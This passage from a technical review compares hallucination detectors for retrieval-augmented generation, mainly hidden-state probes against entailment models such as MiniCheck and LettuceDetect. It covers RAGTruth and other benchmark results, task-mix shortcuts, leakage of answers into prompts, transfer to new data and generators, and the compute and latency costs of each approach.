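The layer was chosen using only training data. It is the 15th from last of 36 layers in the smallest observer and the 20th from last of 48 in the largest. On 5,000 training responses, averaging the response tokens at the chosen layer gave an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, depending on the observer. Averaging them at the final layer gave 0.668 to 0.736. Using only the second-last token of the response, as some earlier probes did, gave 0.632 to 0.703 even at the best layer for that method. A probe on the last token before the response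 scored about 0.52, as expected, because the observer hasn't processed any of the response at that point.

The main results on the test split are below. F1 uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Detector | Parameters | Labels from RAGTruth | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | no | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 3B as a prompted judge | 3 billion | no | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | yes | 0.840 | 0.751 |
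| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | yes | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 3 billion | yes | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | yes | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | yes | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | yes | 0.894 | 0.763 |

Rathmayr and colleagues prompted the four observers to act as judges. They asked each one, in a single pass, whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its score. The observers' AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. Reading the hidden states instead raised AUROC by at least 0.166 for every observer. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's own verdict.

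The comparison with LettuceDetect, the span detector, is much closer. The best probe leads the large version by 0.030, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.015 to 0.045. Two of the probe paper's three authors also built LettuceDetect, so they had no reason to run it badly. Almost all of the probe's lead comes from one task:

| Task | LettuceDetect, large | Probe on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of businesses | 0.897 | 0.880 |
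| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| News summaries | 0.746 | 0.838 |

Summaries reword their source more freely, which may be why a small text-reading network is less accurate on them. The large observers were trained on far more text than LettuceDetect's network, so their advantage on paraphrases may come from better language understanding rather than from using hidden states.

LettuceDetect still has the better F1, 0.792 against 0.763, and changing the threshold wouldn't close the gap, because no threshold raises any probe's F1 by more than 0.006. The two measures can rank the detectors differently because AUROC depends on the ranking of all the responses, including those far from the threshold. A span detector gives a score near zero to every response in which it finds nothing, so it probably separates the hallucinations it misses from responses without hallucinations little better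 than chance. That lowers its AUROC but hardly affects which responses it flags. LettuceDetect is therefore the better detector for a user who needs a yes-or-no answer at about this hallucination rate, and it is a small fraction of the size.

### Holding out a generator

The probe was trained on responses from the same six generators that appear in the test split. To find out how much this helped, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted it in three ways, leaving out one generator at a time.

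First, they removed a generator's responses from training and kept the number of training examples the same. AUROC averaged over the six generators rose by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. Changes for individual generators ranged from a loss of 0.012 to a gain of 0.027.

That test is flawed because every RAGTruth prompt went to all six generators, so a probe that had never read a GPT-4 response would still have trained on other models' responses to the same prompts. The second test also removed those prompts from the training data. AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, and the results for the six generators were consistent with anything from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013.

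Removing a generator while keeping the training set the same size also changes the proportions of the other generators. The third test changed those proportions without removing a generator, and AUROC moved by only 0.001.

Leaving out a generator therefore lowers the probe's score by at most about 0.02, and may not lower it at all. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on the quirks of one model's writing. It is weaker evidence about current models, because all six generators date from 2023 and three are Llama 2 models of different sizes. A probe trained without responses from Llama 2 13B is still trained on responses from the other two sizes.

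### What MiniCheck was asked to do

MiniCheck's 0.663 seems to be the strongest evidence against entailment models. Rathmayr and colleagues gave MiniCheck the same context, question and full response as the probes, and took one verdict for the whole response. They don't mention splitting it into sentences. But Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to check one sentence at a time, and the claims in its synthetic training data average 12 to 19 words.

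The score is also lower than it looks. Ranking the responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, so MiniCheck's verdicts were no more useful than a word count. Within each of the three tasks, MiniCheck scored between 0.490 and 0.605, which means that much of the pooled score came from differences between the tasks. (The best probe also loses something when the tasks are separated, but only falls from 0.894 to an average of 0.859. When it compares only responses of similar length, it still scores 0.881.)

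A result this close to guessing suggests that MiniCheck was failing at an unfamiliar task, and other evidence supports this. *HalluGuard* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on RAGTruth when it checks separate claims, and the 2026 leaders that Hobbs and Hinson list reach about 87% to 90%.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but one puts a rough floor under the other. Suppose a detector has recall $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$ at its threshold. That gives one point on the curve of recall against false alarms. Straight lines from this point to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of

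$$\frac{ft}{2}+\frac{(1-f)(1+t)}{2}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the balanced accuracy. The real curve normally lies on or above those lines, so a balanced accuracy of 84% normally means an AUROC of at least 0.84.

The larger MiniCheck model does about as badly as the small one on whole responses, and far better when it checks one claim at a time. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck reached an AUROC of only 63.1 out of 100 when judging whole question-answering responses from RAGTruth. The gap between 0.84 and 0.663 may therefore not be due to the difference in size between the two MiniCheck models.

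These results don't show how MiniCheck would do on the 2,700 responses if it checked each sentence and used the lowest score. False alarms add up across sentences, so an AUROC of 0.84 on claims could drop on responses. The nearest result is from the Deepchecks system, which checked separate claims with publicly available models and reached an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth. MiniCheck reached 0.577 on whole responses, and the probes reached 0.738 to 0.763. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because of how Deepchecks seems to have averaged its tasks, but they suggest that a fair test would show a gap much smaller than 0.22.

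### How much the RAGTruth labels help

The detectors also differ in their training data. The probes were trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth (*LettuceDetect*, 2025), but MiniCheck was not. A detector trained on RAGTruth's labels can learn its annotators' habits, which gives it an advantage on RAGTruth's test split but not on a user's different documents.

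An experiment by Rathmayr and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. They trained probes on the same four observers using question-answering data, labelled by whether each answer was correct, with no source for the observer to read. On the RAGTruth test split, these probes scored between 0.642 and 0.723, about the same as MiniCheck, even though they had trained on at least 100,000 examples.

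That comparison exaggerates the value of RAGTruth labels in particular, because the other probes had learned to detect incorrect answers rather than unsupported ones. They also used different layers, uncompressed hidden states and lower numerical precision. Still, the comparison shows that the advantage of hidden states over an entailment model's verdict in the main table depends on training, since probes trained on unsuitable labels had no such advantage.

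The comparison with prompted judges has the same problem. Its strength is that it holds the model fixed, but it compares a readout fitted to 15,090 labelled examples with one that had none. It also uses a single untuned prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, worse than guessing, which suggests a poor match between the model and the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never answered "Yes", and its F1 of 0.239 is less than half the 0.517 that flagging every response would give. Rathmayr and colleagues describe their judge scores as lower bounds.

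A fairer test of whether hidden states contain more than a verdict can express would train the verdict as well.

### The same model and the same labels

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector on the same data. They fitted probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B using RAGTruth's labels. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth, using LoRA adapters, to judge from the source and response whether the response was hallucinated. The fine-tuned model does the job of an entailment model, since it reads two texts and returns a score for support. The table gives AUROC out of 100 on RAGTruth's three tasks.

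| Detector | Question answering | News summaries | Descriptions of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to judge | 93.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Best of three probes on Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 76.1 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted only | 88.8 | 82.0 | 86.8 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 80.2 | 62.2 | 79.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 63.0 | 49.0 |

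The probes beat the prompted version of the same model by 6 to 19 points, which agrees with Rathmayr and colleagues' result. But the fine-tuned version beats even the best probe for each task by 5.5 to 9 points, and its F1 is 6 to 14 points higher on all three tasks. So the model's verdict loses information from its hidden states when the model hasn't been trained to give that verdict, but training can prevent this loss.

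Ridder and colleagues found something consistent with this when they modified a detector that reads internal states. Their detector, RAGognizer, is a language model with a small classifier attached to its middle layer, and training adjusts both. AUROC on individual tokens rose from 92.7 to 93.1 when they dropped the requirement that the model still write text well. It rose to 93.7 when they also moved the classifier to the last layer, which made the detector, for practical purposes, an entailment model. In Rathmayr and colleagues' untrained observers, the last layer was clearly worse than the middle. After fine-tuning, it is slightly better, presumably because training has carried the useful information through to the end.

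The prompted GPT-5.4-mini had no RAGTruth training and returned only text-based judgments, yet it scores within about 1.5 points of the best probe on every task. A stronger model evidently makes up for much of the lack of labeled training data.

The two small encoders at the bottom of the table do worse than the probes, but similar networks can do better. LettuceDetect also uses ModernBERT, and its large version scores about 5 to 12 points higher on the same tasks in Rathmayr and colleagues' tests. It was trained on word-level labels, while Parchiev and colleagues' encoders appear to have been trained on one label per response, which gives much less information about where the error is.

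DeBERTa seems to have failed altogether on the descriptions of businesses. Its AUROC is at chance, and its F1 of 78.3% is what a detector would get by flagging every response, since about 64.3% of them are hallucinated. The result is better treated as a failed training run than as a measurement of entailment models.

The fine-tuned judge's results are limited evidence for entailment models, because it had many more adjustable weights than the probes and was trained on a large set of labels from the benchmark itself. On PsiloQA, where the task was to mark unsupported characters, the same kind of judge had about the same AUROC as the best probe (75.8 against 76.0), although its marked spans matched the annotators' more closely. Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labels are scarce and a trained judge when they are plentiful. Their results support the advice about plentiful labels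 well. The advice about scarce labels is plausible but has less support, because the main comparisons don't vary the number of labels.

### Does reading the generator itself help?

All of these RAGTruth probes read the hidden states of an observer model. A probe on the generator's own hidden states might do better, since those states could show, for example, that the model was guessing. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test this, and they couldn't have done so for two of RAGTruth's generators, whose weights aren't public.

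Parchiev and colleagues ran one such test. Qwen3-4B answered questions about passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and the probes read the same model's internal states. The best probe had an AUROC of 78.4, compared with 87.0 for the fine-tuned judge, 84.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 77.7 for DeBERTa. Access to the generator's states therefore didn't bring the probes up to the level of the fine-tuned judge or GPT-5.4-mini, at least for a small model and fairly short passages. The study didn't include an observer probe on the same answers, so its results don't show whether the generator's own states were any better than another model's.

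ReDeEP is an internal-state detector that measures how far a response draws on the source rather than on the model's memory, and it needs no hallucination labels to compute its score. Its developers report an AUROC of 0.824 on RAGTruth responses from Llama 2 13B. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe, which uses labels, scores 0.916 on those responses. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP independently on RAGTruth with two sizes of Llama 2 and found F1 scores of 0.630 and 0.612. None of the other five detectors in their study reached 0.7 on natural hallucinations either.

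Chen and colleagues also tested ReDeEP on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark with longer sources. F1 fell to about 0.53, and between 14% and 22% of the responses were too long for ReDeEP to process. Scores computed only on the responses a detector can process overstate how useful it is.

### Detectors that had not trained on the test data

The comparison is also fairer on datasets that neither detector had trained on. Ridder and colleagues tested many detectors on four sets of question-answering responses: RAGTruth, HaluEval, HDM-Bench (natural errors) and their own dataset, RAGognize. For RAGognize, four language models answered questions about facts too recent for them to have learned in training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers. The table gives AUROC out of 100 for whole responses.

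| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 63.1 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 71.7 | 61.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe with LoRA | 78.1 | 83.3 | 94.9 | 76.3 |
| RAGognizer | 87.4 | 94.9 (trained on it) | 90.4 | 72.7 |

Except in the marked cell, every score is for a dataset the detector had not trained on. The Obeso probe beats MiniCheck on three datasets and ties on the fourth. RAGognizer beats MiniCheck on all three datasets it had not trained on, though only by a point on HDM-Bench. This is better evidence for internal-state detectors than the RAGTruth table, because none of these leads can come from learning one set of annotators' habits.

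Two of the gaps still deserve less weight. MiniCheck again received whole responses, which probably explains most of its poor result on RAGTruth. HaluEval's wrong answers are deliberate fabrications, often to questions that a language model can answer from memory. The Obeso probe was trained to recognise false statements, so it can do well on HaluEval without checking the source. Its lead over MiniCheck disappears on RAGognize, where a model can't answer the questions from memory.

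Ridder and colleagues also ran a test that separates whether a passage supports a response from whether the response is true. They used ConflictQA, which pairs questions about popular subjects with passages that either agree with or contradict what a language model is likely to have memorized.

| Detector | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 98.1 | 95.4 |
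| HHEM-2.1-Open | 97.4 | 93.0 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe with LoRA | 97.4 | 85.1 |
| RAGognizer | 96.1 | 93.8 |

When the passage and memory agree, all four detectors are nearly perfect. When they conflict, the probe trained to detect false statements loses 12 points, while MiniCheck loses fewer than three and has the highest score of any detector in the study. RAGognizer, which also reads internal states, loses about as little as MiniCheck because its training labels recorded whether the source supported each answer. The training labels matter more here than whether a detector reads text or hidden states. For a company whose policy document has just changed, a probe trained to detect false statements would be a poor choice, even though it has the higher average on the other four datasets.

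## Whether accuracy survives new data and new generators

A probe's weights don't transfer to another model, because the hundredth number in a Llama hidden state doesn't correspond to the hundredth number in a Qwen one. The weights also depend on the data and labels used to train the probe. If hallucinations in the training data are concentrated in one kind of task, the probe may learn to recognise the task instead of the hallucinations.

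An entailment model needs only text, so a company can switch generators and keep the same detector. The detector can still lose accuracy, because its training may have covered contracts much less well than news articles, and a newer generator may make subtler errors. It can also learn shortcuts, such as the reliance on word overlap described earlier.

### Recognising the task instead of the hallucination

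In September 2025, Dubanowska and colleagues traced the shortcut in RAGTruth to its mix of tasks. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions of businesses, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The prompts for the descriptions contain structured data in JSON, and a linear probe on the model's hidden states could identify those prompts perfectly.

The researchers therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP on the same responses. For Llama 2 13B, the rule reached 0.809, nearly as high as the 0.824 that ReDeEP's developers report. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC on the 7B model's responses was 0.636 for answers, 0.577 for summaries and a worse-than-chance 0.395 for business descriptions.

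A text-reading detector trained on RAGTruth could use the same shortcut, since its input also includes the JSON. Scoring each task separately removes the advantage, and Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe still averages 0.859, so the shortcut explains little of its accuracy.

### Moving a trained detector to new data

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. They used RAGTruth and SQuAD, for which Llama 3 70B labelled each model's answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the AUROC they report for Llama 2 7B. The sparse-autoencoder classifier reads hidden states after another network has converted them into features meant to be easier to interpret.

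| Detector | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 | – |

Every result in the last two columns is close to guessing. Linear probes and random forests trained on RAGTruth did no better than that on SQuAD with Llama 3 8B or Phi-3.5 Mini.

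These numbers mix two kinds of failure, poor ranking of responses and a threshold that is wrong for the new data. For the first three detectors, the reported AUROC almost exactly matches balanced accuracy, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A detector that flags every response then gets 0.5, even if it still ranks them well. The sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every response on RAGTruth after training on SQuAD. Setting a new threshold with some labelled examples might have restored the accuracy of some of these detectors.

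SAPLMA's 0.552 does seem to have been calculated from scores, so its ranking really was poor. But it did almost as poorly without changing tasks. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 when it was trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task, and 0.55 when it was tested on a different one. The training sets were also small, since RAGTruth has only about 2,500 training responses per generator. The study is good evidence against using a trained probe on new data without testing it there first, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain no signal that transfers.

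Later results are mixed. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes training a linear probe and an extended version on two of three question-answering datasets and testing them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. Neither transferred reliably. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain failed to generalise to others.

*DRIFT* (2026), however, reports AUROC mostly between 72 and 88 out of 100 on unfamiliar datasets for a detector that reads Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for the question alone. With the answer included, the range was 75 to 93. Without the answer, the detector can't check it against a source, so it is probably detecting whether the model has learned about the subject. That signal may transfer between sets of factual questions more easily than a signal of whether a source supports the answer.

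Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without retraining them. Across the four observers, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the dialogue scores, but it does have summaries, so training on the same type of task evidently doesn't guarantee transfer.

### PARALLAX and answers that leak into the prompt

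A benchmark's prompts can also reveal the answer. PARALLAX, a May 2026 study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, examined six datasets and concluded that four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by comparing the wording of the two answers.

To measure this, they built a control that uses only the similarity between the words of the hallucinated and correct answers. Even without hidden states, its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector's score as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the control's. The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, have no answers in the prompt.

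They tested all 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B and four of them on eleven more models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The layer-difference probe is their own and takes the 49,164 inputs mentioned earlier. HaloScope reads hidden states but needs no labels, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether ten extra responses from the model contradict one another.

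| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, the layer-difference probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The leak may not account for the whole drop, since a model's natural mistakes can be harder to detect than ones invented on purpose.

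Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA, the layer-difference probe and a variant of that probe were consistently above chance on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Over the twelve models, SAPLMA averaged 0.706 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.539 and 0.557. The control reaches 0.77 on HaluBench, which makes the result there less impressive, although the paper also describes the control as near chance on that dataset.

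The paper has other inconsistencies. It states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main results include one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78. It also reports scores of both 0.55 and 0.89 for the layer-difference probe on MedHallu. Because of these conflicts, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

### What happens to the published scores

How much to trust an earlier HaluEval score depends on how the study built its prompts. HaluEval supplies answers in pairs, so a study that showed the model only one answer at a time would avoid the leak. A detector could still score well by noticing how invented answers are worded, as Chen and colleagues' near-perfect classifier suggests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in the paper's main datasets, and that length alone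 often identifies them as well as more sophisticated detectors do.

Detectors that read text also benefit from easy benchmarks. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval for a fine-tuned text classifier. Removing the source lowered the classifier's F1 on summaries by 24%, so it made some use of the source. But a high HaluEval score is weak evidence of how either kind of detector would handle natural errors. Pooled RAGTruth scores instead need correcting for their mix of tasks and generators.

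PARALLAX's favourable result for supervised probes is compatible with the 2025 study because the two tested different things. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fitted a new probe for each model and dataset, then tested it on other items from the same dataset, and this worked across twelve models. Dubanowska and colleagues tested fitted detectors on different data. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu did the same with the layer-difference probe, it mostly failed too. Trained on HaluBench, it scored 0.522 on RAGTruth, 0.560 on HaluEval and 0.595 on TruthfulQA. The best transfer between any two datasets was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench. Training on RAGTruth gave 0.307 on HaluBench, which means the probe ranked responses backwards more often than correctly.

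The poor RAGTruth scores in PARALLAX are harder to reconcile with Rathmayr and colleagues' much better ones. Besides its small training set, PARALLAX had only about 100 test responses, split roughly 31 to 69 between the two classes. A detector guessing at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such tests, so the study could easily have missed a weak signal.

### A new generator is easier than a new observer

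A probe can work fairly well on text from a new generator if it keeps reading the same model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models, using each one to read the others' responses. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. That agrees with the Grounding Probe tests, in which leaving a generator out of training lowered the score by at most about 0.02.

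A detector's weights work much less well on a different model's hidden states. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks, training detectors on two families and testing them on the third. SAPLMA averaged 0.51 to 0.52, depending on the target model, and three other trained detectors did no better. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.69 to 0.72.

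Their own detector, CHORD, averaged 0.79 to 0.83 on the six Llama and Qwen models. It uses relationships within a model's hidden states, such as the distances between them at different tokens and layers. These distances can be comparable across models even when the individual values in the hidden states aren't. The labels mostly record whether an answer was correct, so it is unclear whether CHORD would do as well at detecting text that a source doesn't support.

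Using one fixed observer avoids the problem, unless the generator's hidden states contain information that the observer's lack. *External Observers May See More Clearly*, from October 2026, tests whether they do for the task of finding where hallucinated spans begin. Its classifiers label each token as the start of a hallucinated span, its continuation, or supported text. On answers from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the area under the precision-recall curve for span starts was 0.362 with SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.471 with those of Gemma 2 2B.

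Gemma 2 may simply be the better model, so the researchers also had SmolLM2 read RAGTruth answers from the much larger Mistral 7B. Chance level in this test is 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Sequence model (BiLSTM) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
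| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer does better only when the classifier has a CRF, a final layer that scores the whole sequence of labels and so can rule out a continuation that has no start. Its best score is 0.021 above Mistral's best, on a test set with 57 span starts and a single random seed. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own answers, replacing the selected layers with random ones changed one classifier's score by 0.05, more than twice that gap. The result is therefore too weak to show that outside observers are better, but it makes a large advantage for the generator's own states look unlikely, at least for small models.

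### Entailment models under the same changes

The accuracy of text-reading detectors also varies with the generator. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) compared nine measures of factual consistency and found that their performance differed substantially between categories of summarisation model. It also found that the types of error changed over time.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results show a similar spread across generators for both kinds of detector. The large version of LettuceDetect, which reads only text, ranged from an AUROC of 0.731 on GPT-3.5's responses to 0.885 on Llama 2 13B's. The best probe ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama 2 13B's. Both detectors' training data included responses from all six generators, so unfamiliar writing can't explain the variation. The two GPT models make errors less often, and those errors may just be harder to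 detect.

LLM-AggreFact already tests how well MiniCheck transfers to new data, because MiniCheck was trained on other text. MiniCheck's results there are uneven, but most are well above chance. It did worse on peer reviews, where *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.5 out of 100 when it compared whole review comments with the papers they discussed. The system built for that task scored about 63. Splitting the comments into smaller claims lowered MiniCheck's score to 54.0.

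Fact-checking systems that search for their own evidence can lose much more accuracy. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four datasets. The model that did best on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, had a macro F1 of 0.70 on that dataset and 0.31 on ClimateCheck. Replacing the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models, so failed searches probably cause much of the difficulty. An entailment model with a fixed source would avoid some of that difficulty.

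These tests aren't equivalent to the 2025 study of probes, because MiniCheck was trained on a deliberately varied mixture of examples, while each of those probes was trained on one dataset. MiniCheck's steadier results may therefore come from broader training rather than from reading text. PARALLAX doesn't settle this either, because SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to compare a model's responses with one another, not with a source.

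Ridder and colleagues' test from the previous section is the closest thing to an even comparison. In that test, RAGognizer beat MiniCheck on all three datasets that RAGognizer had not seen before. MiniCheck is at a disadvantage on whole responses, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that internal-state detectors always fail on new data.

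## What each kind of detector costs to run and maintain

The cost of running a detector depends largely on how often it has to process the source. An entailment model processes it again for every claim, an observer processes it once, and a probe on the generator's own hidden states doesn't need to process it because the generator already has. Labels, upkeep and access to the model can cost more than the computing.

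### Counting operations

A forward pass, in which a model processes a text once without writing anything, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An entailment model with $P$ parameters that checks $n$ claims against $m$ chunks therefore needs about

$$2P \times n \times m \times L$$

operations, where $L$ is the number of tokens in each pair of chunk and claim.

Checking a 300-token response with ten claims of 30 tokens each against a 4,000-token source cut into eight chunks produces 80 pairs of 530 tokens each, or 42,400 tokens. An entailment model with 0.4 billion parameters processes these in about $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations. An 8-billion-parameter observer processes the source and the response once, a total of 4,300 tokens, in about $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations.

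A linear probe on hidden states that the generator has already computed needs only one multiplication and one addition per number. For 300 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, that is about $2.5 \times 10^6$ operations, roughly 14 million times fewer than the entailment model needs.

The table adds three more detectors and shows what happens when a splitter turns the ten sentences into 30 atomic claims.

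| Detector | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the generator's existing states | $2.5 \times 10^{6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{6}$ |
| Span detector, 0.4 billion parameters | $3.4 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Observer, 3 billion parameters | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Entailment model, 0.4 billion parameters | $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ |
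| Observer, 8 billion parameters | $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Entailment model, 7 billion parameters, whole source for each claim | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ |

The small entailment model needs half as many operations as the 8-billion-parameter observer when there are ten claims, and about 50% more when there are 30. The two need the same number when the number of claims roughly equals the ratio of their sizes, here 8 / 0.4 = 20, and the length of the source hardly changes this. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, they are equal at about eight claims. The smaller observer is often the sensible choice, since its AUROC on RAGTruth was only 0.015 below that of the largest observer.

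Splitting the response into atomic claims also adds about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations if an 8-billion-parameter model reads the response and writes 600 tokens of claims. The model writes those tokens one at a time, which takes much longer than doing the same number of operations in a single forward pass.

Software can avoid most of the computation counted for the 7-billion-parameter entailment model. In a model that processes text from left to right, as most language models do, the source's hidden states don't depend on the claim that follows, so the software can store them and reuse them for every claim. This reduces the count for ten claims to about $6.0 \times 10^{13}$. Small encoders can't reuse hidden states this way, because their attention runs in both directions and the claim affects the hidden states of the source.

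The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another in attention. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, this adds only about 7% to the rule's estimate at 4,300 tokens, but it would double the estimate at about 60,000 tokens.

### Savings compared with what?

Papers on probes often report very large savings in computation, but the size of the saving depends on the baseline. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports up to 100 times fewer operations than repeated sampling, the approach behind semantic entropy. In the worked example, an 8-billion-parameter generator would need about $4.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations to write ten extra responses, even if it reused its work on the source. The small entailment model checks all ten claims with fewer operations than that. The factor of 100 is a good reason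 to prefer a probe to repeated sampling, but it doesn't measure the saving over entailment.

*DRIFT* reports that its detector adds less than 0.1% of the computation the language model needs to generate one token. Estimated from parameter counts, this holds only for the smallest versions. The detectors have 3 to 37 million parameters, so running one on a single hidden state from a 7-billion-parameter model takes between 0.04% and 0.5% of the computation for one token. The version in the main experiments reads the hidden state of every token in the question, which multiplies the computation. Even so, it adds only around 0.1% or less to the computation for a 100-token answer, so the exact figure makes no practical difference. The detector can also run on the question alone while the model starts its answer, in which case it adds no waiting time.

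### Measured times

Operation counts predict waiting time poorly when the texts are short. On RAGTruth's test responses, Rathmayr and colleagues measured 81 ms for the large version of LettuceDetect and 60 ms for a 3-billion-parameter observer, although the observer has more than seven times as many parameters. When they included a larger set of shorter texts, LettuceDetect was faster, at 37 ms compared with 49 ms for the observer. Fixed overheads probably explain part of this, since a small network can't fully use a large graphics processor (GPU).

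In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed timings for probes on the generator's own states. They had Llama 2 7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages and timed five probes, from a small network on averaged hidden states to transformers that read every layer and token. Bespoke Labs gives its own figure for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on its documentation page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

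| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base and large, one response | A100 | 53 and 81 ms |
| Observers with 3, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, one response | A100 | 60, 119, 120 and 198 ms |
| MiniCheck-FT5, one whole response | GTX 1080 | 131 ms |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | "a single modern GPU" | about 200 ms, or under 100 ms with optimisations |
| Probes on the generator's states, in batches | A100 | 0.15 to 5.62 ms per response |
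| The same probes, one response at a time | A100 | 1.55 to 6.66 ms |
| Llama 2 7B writing an answer | A100 | 4.33 s |

Only the rows for LettuceDetect and the observers are directly comparable. MiniCheck-FT5 was timed on a GTX 1080, a much older consumer card, and would be faster on an A100. Bespoke Labs doesn't give the length of the document, and its figure appears to be for one claim. If so, checking ten claims one after another would take about two seconds. A GPU can process several claims together, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

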